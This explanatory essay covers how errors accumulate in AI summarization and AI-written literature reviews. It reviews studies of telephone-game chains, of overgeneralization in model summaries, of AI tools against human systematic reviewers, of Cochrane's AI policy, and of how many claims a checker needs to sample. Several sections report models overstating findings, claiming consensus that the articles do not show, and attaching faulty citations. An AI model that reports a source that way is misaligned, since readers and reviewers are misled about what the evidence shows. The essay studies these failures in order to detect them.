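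That experiment replaced most or all of the original data at each step. When the researchers kept 10% of it, the damage was much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argued that replacement is unrealistic because new text is added to the web alongside the old. In their experiments, models trained on the original data plus all the data generated since did not collapse.

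A simple case shows why. Suppose each "model" only estimates an average from *n* data points, and the first estimate has error variance *σ*²/*n*. If each later model sees only *n* points generated by the one before it, every generation adds a new error of the same size, and after *k* generations the variance is

*k* × *σ*²/*n*

If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*k* of the total at generation *k*, so its error counts for less. The variance is then

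(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²) × *σ*²/*n*

which never exceeds about 1.64 times the original. After ten generations, it is ten times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for linear regression.

But *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows, also in a simplified mathematical setting, that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its data set grows. The two results are compatible, because an error can stay bounded without shrinking toward zero. In practice, developers filter their data and often add generated text on purpose. Models have kept improving since 2024 while the amount of AI text online has grown, so the general collapse that some people feared has not happened.

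But these results concern average error, and a model can be very accurate on average while repeating a particular falsehood. Keeping the original data helps only if those data cover the subject. A training set could include every web page from before 2024, and none would contradict the claim that bixonimania exists, because nobody had any reason to write that it didn't.

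## What repeated summarizing does to a finding

Bixonimania was false from the start, but a sound finding can also become false if each summary slightly changes the one before. Researchers have studied this with chains like the game of telephone, in which each person or language model receives only the previous version of a text and passes on a new one.

### People shortening medical abstracts

A chain of summaries can lose information because the text gets shorter or because it passes through several people. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) separated these two effects. They chose 16 abstracts from the New England Journal of Medicine, each about 2,000 characters long, on vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition. Online workers shortened each abstract in five steps, to about 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and 64 characters, the last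 being roughly ten words. Each worker saw only the previous version. For comparison, workers also wrote summaries of every length directly from the abstract. Each abstract had eight chains and eight direct summaries per length, for a total of 256 summaries at each length.

The team listed the facts in each abstract under four headings: the participants (such as their age or number), the intervention, the outcomes and the conclusion. Three workers judged whether each summary captured a fact fully, captured only its essence, left it out or contradicted it. The team then reviewed their judgments.

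Chained summaries preserved fewer facts in full than direct summaries of the same length. The loss was greatest for the conclusion, which chained summaries represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often. The table shows how much of the fully preserved information concerned the participants and how much the conclusion.

| Length in characters | Participants, chain | Participants, direct | Conclusion, chain | Conclusion, direct |
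|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38% | 35% | 10% | 14% |
| 250 | 36% | 32% | 12% | 16% |
| 125 | 32% | 25% | 8% | 18% |
| 64 | 29% | 14% | 4% | 13% |

These figures are shares of the content that survived, not survival rates. They show that people who worked from the abstract dropped details about the participants as space ran out, while the chains kept those details but lost the conclusion.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this "tunnel vision", and one of the abstracts they used helps to explain it. Coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. A worker can copy "men and women" without understanding the study, but preserving this conclusion requires keeping several pieces of information and how they relate. One chain ended with a summary that contradicted the conclusion. Across all the chains, key phrases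 became more likely to survive with each further step while facts became less likely to, so later summaries often kept the right words but lost the relationship between them.

Among workers who summarized the abstract directly, those who scored well on a quiz about the topic lost significantly fewer facts. In the chains, quiz scores made no significant difference, probably because even an expert can't restore something that the previous summary left out. But workers who started from the best available summary preserved most kinds of fact, though not the conclusion, at least as well as those who read the abstract, which was long and full of jargon.

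### Language models in long chains

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and Mistral. They started with 20 human-written texts and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. They did not measure whether the texts stayed accurate.

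The texts drifted toward stable end states, which the researchers call attractors. To locate one, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value after 50 steps, *y*, from its value in the original text, *x*:

*y* = *a* + *s* × *x*

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves any starting value toward *a*/(1 − *s*), and does so faster when *s* is closer to zero. Suppose reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with *a* = 8 and *s* = 0.2. A text that starts at 5 reaches 9 after one chain, a text that starts at 15 reaches 11, and further chains would move both toward 10.

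For every combination of model, task and property, Perez and colleagues found a point toward which the texts drifted. The pull was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing a text, so texts drifted more when the task gave the model more freedom. The direction depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied accuracy in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. They split each version into individual claims and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check how many claims the original text supported.

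One news article reported that a lorry driver had been fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After the article had been translated into Thai and back ten times, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. After 100 times, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, which had also caused an explosion.

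Translation through French, German or Dutch did much less damage. In Llama's news chains, accuracy declined more than four times as steeply through Thai as through French. The worst results came from chains that went through four languages in each round and used one of the two models, chosen at random, for each translation. Nearly all the damage came in the first ten rounds, or 50 translations, after which the original supported only 5.4% of the claims. After 100 rounds it supported 4%.

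Two changes reduced the loss. One was lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. In French chains with Llama, accuracy at a temperature near zero dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. A likely reason is that a model with almost no randomness gives the same output for the same input, so once a text comes back from a round trip unchanged, later round trips will leave it unchanged too. Perez and colleagues likewise found that higher temperatures strengthened the drift in rephrasing.

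The other change was a stricter prompt. Llama preserved more when instructed not to add, omit or modify any detail than when simply asked to translate. Mohamed and colleagues tested both changes on only 30 articles. They also had models rephrase 30 articles in English, and accuracy fell too, so translation is not the only cause.

### What newer models have shown

More capable models can pass a text along almost perfectly if that is all they have to do. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave DeepSeek-v4-flash short work briefs containing twelve facts each and told it to pass on the complete brief through six steps. Between 97.3% and 100% of the facts survived, depending on the message format. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82%.

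In the small model's chains, Zeng also replaced a person's name with a false one after the third step. The false name was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of chains. No later step could have corrected it, because nothing else in the brief revealed the right name.

Losses are much larger when the model has to decide what matters. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran 100-step chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to share "the important parts" of each message. One of their starting texts was a made-up 195-word news article about library renovations, with 26 details to track. On average, about nine details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Hedged wording had a half-life of one step, and percentages and quotations lasted only slightly longer.

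The articles also shrank to about 50 words. Ghafouri and Ferrara had no 50-word summaries written directly from the originals to compare against, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from repetition and how much from shortening. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' design would have separated the two effects.

A second experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 steps all were close to 4.4. The chains made overconfident versions milder, but they also made tentative ones more confident, so a cautious scientific finding is likely to come out sounding more certain than it should. People who read texts from the ends of the chains found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

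Small errors can also accumulate when models edit documents. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models documents from 52 fields and asked for 20 edits in a row. The edits came in pairs, and the second should have undone the first, so any difference from the original was damage. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merge them again. The three leading models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, damaged an average of 25% of the content.

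Gemini's documents scored 96.8 out of 100 for similarity to the original after two edits and 80.9 after 20. At a constant rate of loss, as in the formula from the first section, the final score would have been about 72, so the loss slowed. Even so, scores after two edits did not reliably predict scores after 20. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two edits, then fell to 48 and 64. Newer models have since replaced these and may well do better.

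### Summaries that claim more than the study did

If errors in summaries were random, some summaries would overstate a finding and others would understate it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that most models they tested tended to overstate. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

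- A statement about a specific group or number becomes a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moves to the present tense, so that "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- A finding becomes a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such generalization, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect.

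This broad definition of overgeneralizing includes present-tense statements that the evidence may fully support. Of the 200 original abstracts, 54% contained a generalization of some kind. The models' percentages show how often they widened a claim, whether or not the wider claim was false. The comparison with experts is more informative because the same definition applied to their summaries and the models'. For full articles, the odds of a generalization were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts wrote for a medical digest.

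Setting the temperature to zero instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a generalization by 76%. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them generalize more often. With that instruction, ChatGPT-4o generalized in 80 of the 100 medical summaries. Stricter prompts did help in the translation chains, but those prompts specified exactly what to preserve. A general request for accuracy doesn't specify that changing "reduced" to "reduces" is an error.

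In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may have learned the habit from scientists, who also overgeneralize. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect that people who rate answers during a model's training prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. A 2026 follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, found that language models rated general scientific statements more highly than laypeople or experts did. That might explain why models use such statements so often, but the follow-up did not repeat the summarizing test. Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025, so the rates they found may not apply to current models.

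### One sentence through three layers

The following example is invented. It shows how three small changes can add up to a serious one.

| Layer | Sentence | What the author dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | Among 84 nurses on night shifts, a 20-minute nap before work may have reduced medication errors, but only in those who had slept less than six hours. | |
| First summary | A 20-minute nap before a night shift may reduce medication errors, but only in nurses who have slept less than six hours. | The sample |
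| Second summary | A nap before a night shift reduces medication errors in nurses who have slept too little. | The hedge |
| Third summary | Napping before a night shift reduces medication errors. | The condition |

Each summary looks reasonable beside the sentence above it, so a checker who makes only those comparisons may approve all three. But the third summary includes well-rested nurses, for whom the study found no benefit. A hospital relying on it could introduce naps for its whole night staff. The third summary also omits that the evidence came from 84 people.

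### Errors inside a review-writing system

Errors can compound even within a single AI research assistant, because it searches, then plans, then writes, and each stage depends on the one before. *Structure-Guided Memory Consolidation for Mitigating Compounding Errors in Literature Review Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a review that GPT-4.1 wrote about recognizing emotions from brain activity. When the search misses relevant papers, the outline can acquire irrelevant headings, and the text under those headings then strays from the topic. Editing the finished text is a poor remedy, because every sentence may be accurate but off topic.

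Their system runs a new search for each main heading and uses the results to divide that heading into subheadings. While drafting, it returns to the papers up to four times to look for better evidence. It checks the output of every stage against feedback on earlier mistakes before the next stage begins.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 20 topics and then removed one part at a time. The table shows the results for reviews of 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words). A statement counts as supported if the passages it cites fully back it up.

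| Version | Supported statements | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.2% | 89.3% |
| One search and one outline | 94.4% | 88.6% |
| One reading of the papers | 97.9% | 79.0% |
| No checks between stages | 97.8% | 80.8% |

Returning to the papers cut the share of citations that didn't support their statement from 21% to 11%. The full system also beat two earlier ones, AutoSurvey and SurveyX, by about 11 percentage points on this measure. That comparison is less fair, because the AutoSurvey figures come from its developers' 2024 report and may partly reflect an older model.

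The evidence that errors accumulate between stages is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. Nobody planted an error in the search and followed it into the text, as Zeng followed the false name. Zhang and colleagues report that scores fall as reviews get longer, but the decline is clear only for the simplest system, and uneven even there. That system's share of supported statements was 78% at 8,000 tokens, 71% at 16,000, 80% at 32,000 and 69% at 64,000. AutoSurvey's share stayed between 81% and 83%.

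The system also did worse outside this test. Zhang and colleagues put a version online, where it has written about 40,000 reviews. In a sample of 10,000, the share of citations that supported the statement they were attached to ranged from 71% in economics to 81% in physics. GPT-4o scored the citations, so these figures also depend on its accuracy.

### When the source is still within reach

Literature reviews differ from all these chains. Unlike translators, reviewers have to leave out almost everything they read. They also read many documents, some of which may contradict a damaged claim, and any likely series of reviews would be far shorter than a hundred steps. The 5.4% accuracy after ten rounds of translation therefore can't be used to estimate what happens when reviews cite each other. The losses in the first few steps are more relevant, and hedges disappeared quickly even with a recent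 model.

The most important difference is that a reviewer can usually go back to the primary study. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much such access helps, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In each chain, eight copies of a model each played one round. Each left the next player a note of at most 300 characters, based on the note it had received and its own round. In another version, the writer could also read the full record of every earlier round, but the notes were not any longer.

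Liu compared both with a single player who remembered all eight rounds. Ordinary chains did worse than the single player for all six models tested. On the ten games where each model's chain lost the most, writing from the full record recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Across all 56 games, it recovered about 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Instructions to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference.

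This result comes from games rather than papers, but it matches that of the 2019 experiment with people. At the same length, a summary of the source was better than a summary of a summary. Players also corrected few errors in the notes. In the two strongest models' chains, the next player corrected a false statement only 16% to 20% of the time, despite having new evidence from its own round, which a reviewer who reads only an earlier review lacks.

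In a pipeline that reopens the primary study at every layer, each layer can start again from the original wording, so the pipeline isn't a chain in this sense. Some of the literature does work like a chain, as the indirect citations in medical papers show. Reopening the study also doesn't prevent errors within a single step. The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested were given the original text and still overgeneralized.

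Every summary has to omit something, so Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI literature tools should report how much they removed and how easily a reader can recover it.

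## Checking AI-written reviews by sample

Most people who check a long review compare a sample of its claims with the original papers and judge the rest by the result. The reliability of that judgment depends on how often AI research assistants make mistakes and how many of those mistakes a careful reader notices.

### A test against 102 articles

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (November 2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues tested AI tools on a literature whose contents they already knew. Schultz and two others had earlier reviewed by hand 102 articles from 1968 to 2023 that contain the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern in which warm, dry air flows over a moist layer and can bring severe storms to western Europe. Of these articles, 18 discuss the plume in some depth and 84 mention it in passing.

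The team withheld the earlier review from the tools and began with a search. Without a university's journal subscriptions, five tools each found at most 42 of the 102 articles, and together they found 57.

For the remaining tasks, three tools received all 102 articles as PDFs, so their results didn't depend on how well they could search. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents, which work with files on the user's computer. The third tool, Google's NotebookLM, answers only from documents that the user uploads. Each tool built a database with one row per article, which recorded how the article used the term and gave a supporting quotation with its page number. Each then wrote a synthesis on ten themes, including gaps for future research.

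A script searched each PDF for the quotations that the database attributed to it. The team also compared four of the 17 fields with the database behind the human review. Two storm researchers, who didn't know which tool had written which synthesis, rated each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria. One was Schultz, and the other had no part in the earlier review.

| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
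|---|---|---|---|
| Database quotations that match the article word for word | 100 of 100 | 94 of 101 | 101 of 101 |
| Substantial articles recognized | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Passing mentions mistaken for substantial ones | 66 of 84 | 65 of 84 | 34 of 84 |
| Articles cited in the synthesis | 27 | 41 | 79 |
| Substantial articles cited in the synthesis | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
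| Accuracy, Schultz / second expert | 3.7 / 3.8 | 4.2 / 3.7 | 4.3 / 3.6 |
| Insight, Schultz / second expert | 3.2 / 2.4 | 3.4 / 2.3 | 4.2 / 2.5 |

A checker who looked only at quotations would have given Codex a perfect score. But Codex classed 84 articles as substantial when only 18 were, so anyone relying on its database would think the plume had received more than four times as much attention as it had.

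The tools also erred in opposite directions. The human database marks seven articles as describing a prefrontal trough, a line of low pressure ahead of a cold front. Codex recognized only one of the seven but raised no false alarms. NotebookLM recognized six and also reported a trough in 33 articles where the human database records none.

The experts found the syntheses largely accurate but not very insightful. The syntheses were most overconfident about how far the literature agrees. The tools had been told not to describe anything as a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, yet all three overstated the agreement, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". NotebookLM's synthesis contained two direct quotations, both with faulty references. One sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript and didn't appear in the cited article. Another synthesis said that a warm conveyor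 belt, which is a stream of warm air, brought in cooler air. On future research, Codex and Claude Code proposed several of the same topics as the human review, while NotebookLM only repeated gaps already named in the articles.

The study covered one topic, with one run per tool, and newer models have replaced the ones the team used in July and August. The low marks for insight may partly reflect the prompt, which penalized unsupported statements and never asked for interpretation. The experts gave the same rating only 24% of the time and came within one point of each other 67% of the time. However, the conclusion that the tools extract text better than they judge it doesn't depend on those ratings, because the database scores also support it.

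### Two readers and a protocol

Systematic reviewers have long assumed that any single reader will make mistakes. Their protocol sets in advance the question, the databases to search and the criteria for including a study, which makes it harder to change the rules after seeing the results. Two people independently screen the search results, and two independently extract data from the studies that qualify. When the two disagree, they discuss the case or a third person decides, a step called adjudication.

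Adding a second screener can reduce the number of relevant studies missed. Flemyng and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, put the risk that a single screener wrongly excludes a relevant study at 13%. If two screeners miss studies independently and keep any study that either one selects, they miss only 0.13², or 1.7%, of the relevant studies. Real pairs miss more when both find the same abstracts confusing.

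It takes less work to have one person extract the data and a second verify them. The verifier sees an answer before reading the paper, which may make a wrong answer easier to accept.

### How often people get the data wrong

Evidence on human data extraction is limited, but all of it suggests that errors are common. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only six studies that measured them. In one, by Horton and colleagues, median error rates were between 24% and 28%, and experienced reviewers did no better than beginners. By contrast, in pilot data reported in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, less experienced people made more errors. Errors in that pilot were most common in numerical results.

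In another of the six studies, Gøtzsche and colleagues checked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials had an error large enough to matter by their standard. They recalculated ten of these in full, and the pooled result was wrong in seven.

Figures about extraction errors are themselves prone to extraction errors. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, write that around 15% of extracted items contain errors, and link to the review by Mathes and colleagues. The closest figure in that review is Horton and colleagues' rate of 12% to 16%, which counts only wrong values. Including values that reviewers overlooked brings the total to about 25%. Mathes and colleagues also describe a study of Cochrane reviews as covering 42 reviews in their text and 34 in a table, with errors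 in half of them. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, apparently referring to the same study, reports errors in 20 of 34 (59%).

Double extraction helps, though less than one might hope. Buscemi and colleagues found that two independent extractors made fewer errors than one extractor and a verifier, but took 49 minutes longer on average. Mathes and colleagues give the difference in errors as 21.7%. They call it a risk difference in the text and a relative difference in a table, so it isn't clear whether the figure is in percentage points.

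*Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports a randomized trial in which 100 graduate students extracted results from drug trials and from trials of other treatments. After double-checking, the extracted data still had errors for 45% of the drug trials and 40% of the others, down from 65% and 60%.

Those rates may be compatible with Horton and colleagues' 25%, because the trial counted a study as wrong if any of its numbers was wrong. If each study has four numbers, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, 59% of studies will contain an error. To bring that down to 40%, double-checking would have to reduce the error rate per number to 12%. On this rough estimate, double-checking caught about four errors in ten.

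These errors are common, but they don't seem to ruin most reviews. In the study of Cochrane reviews, every data-handling error changed a summary result but none changed a review's conclusions, according to its authors. Buscemi and colleagues found no significant effect on any of six pooled estimates. Many extraction errors are small, and others affect details that the conclusion doesn't depend on.

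### AI against human reviewers

AI has beaten human reviewers in several recent tests of screening and extraction. In screening, sensitivity is the share of relevant studies kept, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records rejected. Low sensitivity is usually worse than low specificity, because people can still drop a wrongly included study when they read its full text, but nobody looks again at an excluded one.

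*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) introduced otto-SR, a system that uses language models to carry out a review from search to analysis. The team used it to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an international network of researchers known for rigorous systematic reviews. This took two days, which they compare to about 12 years of ordinary work. A later version of the paper describes how they tested each stage.

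| Task | Test material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, sensitivity | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening, specificity | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction, accuracy | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

For screening, the correct answers were the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts, so a screener would be marked wrong for keeping a study that those reviewers had wrongly rejected. For extraction, the team settled the correct answers by blinded adjudication.

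In the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and it typically excluded none wrongly. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original reviews, since the system was also updating those reviews. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significance. Two people had checked the system's output before the team ran those analyses, so this part of the test supports using AI with thorough human checking and is weaker evidence for using AI alone.

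The human researchers in the first two tests were at graduate level, and Cao and colleagues built the system they were evaluating, but these facts probably don't fully explain a 15-point gap in sensitivity. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* found a larger gap. Its best combination of model and prompt kept every relevant abstract in a set of 800, while the best human screener kept 77.5%. That study used models like GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken.

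People and AI can also divide the work. A Cochrane training presentation summarizes a comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, in which either two people or a person and Claude extracted the data. The share of incorrect extractions was 9.0% with Claude and 11.0% without, and major errors were about equally common (2.5% and 2.7%). Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

An accuracy of 93.1% on 4,495 data points still leaves about 310 errors. Users running the system on a new review wouldn't know which data points were wrong, so somebody has to look for the errors.

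### What Cochrane and its partners ask for

In 2025, Cochrane and three similar organizations agreed on a common policy, which Flemyng and colleagues set out. Under it, authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigor of their review. They remain responsible for the result and must disclose any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgment, such as whether a study qualifies. They should decide on its use while writing the protocol. The policy describes pairing a human screener with an AI one as promising for rapid reviews, which often have only one human screener.

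More detailed guidance followed in March 2026. Cochrane's summary of it sorts uses of AI into five categories, from acceptable to unacceptable. Two of these require different kinds of checking. "Human verification required" typically means that a person reads the entire output and corrects it. "Requires validation within the review" means that the authors measure how well the tool performs on their own material, usually on a sample, and rely on it only if it performs adequately. The guidance allows authors to use AI search agents to explore a subject, but not for the formal search.

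Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, currently recommends one or the other for tools built on language models. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng also advises against using a tool if the only evidence for it comes from its developers or from weak methods. By that criterion, otto-SR would need an independent test before authors adopted it. A 2025 systematic review by Clark and colleagues, quoted in a King's College London guide, similarly found no support for using generative AI in evidence synthesis without human involvement.

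There is no agreed standard for how accurate a tool must be, but Cochrane has set limits for its own trial, CESAR, which compares AI tools with the usual human methods in about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. As in some drug trials, investigators can drop a poor performer or add a new candidate without starting again. CESAR will drop a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if even an optimistic estimate puts it below 95%. For extraction, the corresponding limits are 92% and 97%. Major errors must not exceed 3%, and the goal is 2% or less.

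People would struggle to meet some of these standards. The human screeners in the otto-SR test had a sensitivity of 81.7%, and two-person extraction in Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison had 2.7% major errors. If the studies defined their terms in the same way, both figures would meet the minimum but miss the goal. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and aimed to have results in the latter part of 2026.

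### How many claims to check

Suppose that a share *p* of the claims in a review are wrong, and that a checker who examines a wrong claim recognizes the error with probability *s*. A claim drawn at random then reveals an error with probability *ps*. The chance that *n* such claims reveal nothing is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding something:

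*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ps*)

The table shows the result for three error rates. The lowest, 0.39%, is Zhao and colleagues' estimate of the rate of nonexistent references for arXiv. The second is CESAR's goal for major errors, and the third is the rate of major citation errors in medical papers.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Checker catches every error | Checker catches half | Checker catches a third |
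|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39% | 767 checks | 1,535 | 2,303 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 | 448 |
| 8% | 36 | 74 | 111 |

At the lowest rate, sampling won't work for a single paper, which may have only fifty references. Software can look up a whole reference list for a few cents, so there is little reason to sample for nonexistent references. Sampling makes more sense for errors that only a reader can catch, like unsupported citations and dropped qualifications, which are also more common. But the students' double-checking caught only about four errors in ten, so a real checker may need two or three times as many checks as a perfect one.

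The same formula shows how much comfort to take from a clean sample. If *n* checks find no errors, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which such luck would have had only a 5% chance. With a perfect checker, that means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small *p* the answer is close to

3/*n*

If fifty checks find no errors, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 6%, or about 60 wrong claims in a review of 1,000. If the checker catches only a share *s* of errors, the upper bound after *n* clean checks is 3/(*ns*). When *s* is 0.4, fifty clean checks rule out only error rates above 15%. Even a perfect checker would need about 150 checks that find no major errors to show that the rate of major errors is below CESAR's 2% goal.

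When a sample turns up errors, correcting only those errors is not enough. Two errors in fifty checks suggest an error rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%. In a review of 1,000 claims, that range corresponds to 5 to 137 wrong claims, and correcting the two leaves the others in place. The sensible response is to look for the cause, and either check the remaining claims or redo the affected part of the review.

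All of this assumes that the checker draws claims one by one from the whole collection. Checking everything in a few documents is often more convenient, but it is more likely to miss every error because errors tend to cluster. In İlter's corrected audit, two of the 50 papers contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references. Checking a random fifth of all the references would miss all 13 only about 5% of the time. Checking every reference in ten randomly chosen papers would take a similar amount of work but miss all 13 at least 40% of the time.

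### Why critical claims need their own check

A random sample treats all claims alike, although a review's conclusion may depend on only a few of them. Imagine a review with 1,000 claims, of which ten are critical. A random sample of 50 will contain half a critical claim on average. The probability that it contains none is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 0.60

so about 60% of the time the checker will not have looked at a single claim that the conclusion depends on. If exactly one critical claim is false, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 950 checks, while comparing the ten critical claims with their primary studies takes ten.

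Let *h* be the harm a claim would do if it were false and nobody noticed. Checking the claim prevents *p* × *s* × *h* of harm on average. A checker with limited time should start with the claims for which this product is largest relative to the effort of checking. A critical claim is by definition one that would change the conclusion if it were false, so *h* is much larger for critical claims than for ordinary ones. Unless critical claims are far more reliable or far harder to check than the others, the checker should check all of them first.

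Checking the critical claims helps much more than checking a random sample. Suppose that each claim independently has an 8% chance of being wrong. Without any checking, there is only a 43% chance that all ten critical claims are correct. Checking a random sample of 50 claims and correcting every error found raises this to about 45%. Checking all ten critical claims and catching 80% of the errors raises it to 85%. If a second person checks the same ten and also catches 80% of the errors, independently of which ones the first person missed, the chance rises to 97%.

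With a budget of 50 checks, that leaves 40 for a random sample of the other 990 claims. If those 40 contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 7.5% instead of 6%, a small loss of precision. The sample still matters because claims that are harmless individually can mislead when combined. If an assistant has strengthened the wording of every third finding, the whole review will sound too confident even though no single sentence is decisive. A sample is a good way to detect that kind of pattern. It can also concentrate on passages where tools are known to do badly. Given the Spanish plume test, statements about what the literature agrees on would be a priority.

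Systematic reviewers already follow a version of this rule. Mathes and colleagues argue that two people don't always need to extract all the data. They say a review team can focus on the data behind its conclusions, such as the primary outcomes, and spend less effort on details such as patient characteristics. They quote Cochrane's standards, which make double extraction optional for study characteristics but describe it as "particularly important for outcome data". The US Institute of Medicine asks for at least two people working independently to extract "quantitative and other critical data".

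The rule depends on knowing which claims are critical. The most direct test is to remove a claim, or assume it is false, and see whether the conclusion still holds. In a meta-analysis, that means recalculating the result with one study left out at a time, much as Xu and colleagues did for retracted trials. In a narrative review, it takes judgment, and Al Kalbani and colleagues advise researchers to judge each article's importance themselves. Their results do suggest that AI could produce a first list for a person to cut down. All three tools recognized all 18 substantial articles, and their only mistakes were articles they wrongly added. However, nobody has shown that the tools would be as thorough on another topic, or with claims instead of articles.

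### What a sample can't show

A checker can sample only what is in the review, so sampling can't reveal the articles it missed. In the Spanish plume test, the five tools named only real articles in their searches, so a check for nonexistent references would have found no errors. But their lists contained only 4 to 12 of the 18 substantial articles.

The tools also missed older articles more often, finding 78% of those from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Much of the difference came from access. After a team member logged in to the university library, the number of articles Codex found rose from 42 to 82, and the number Claude Code found rose from 15 to 79. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. The choice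 of database also mattered. A search for the phrase returned 183 results in Google Scholar, which covers full texts, and 11 in Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords.

Missing papers can change the character of a review. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reviews of research on how food systems change. The model and the researchers each selected papers from the same set of 280, and their selections overlapped by only 20%. The review based on the model's selection was mainstream and politically neutral. The researchers' selection included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, and the resulting review was critical and paid more attention to power, though nobody had asked for either slant. Lahlou and colleagues call this the "bias of ignorance" and consider it the only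 problem on their list that better prompts can't fix.

The high sensitivity of otto-SR doesn't resolve this worry either. In the screening test, the system identified 96.7% of the relevant studies among the records it received, but those records didn't include studies that the original search had missed.

To sample for omissions, checkers need papers from a source outside the review. They might ask a specialist for twenty relevant papers, or take them from an older review, and count how many the new review found. If it found all twenty, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper bound on the share it missed at about 15%. That bound is optimistic, because papers that a specialist remembers are probably easier to find than the rest. A fuller check means repeating the search, ideally with different tools and better access.

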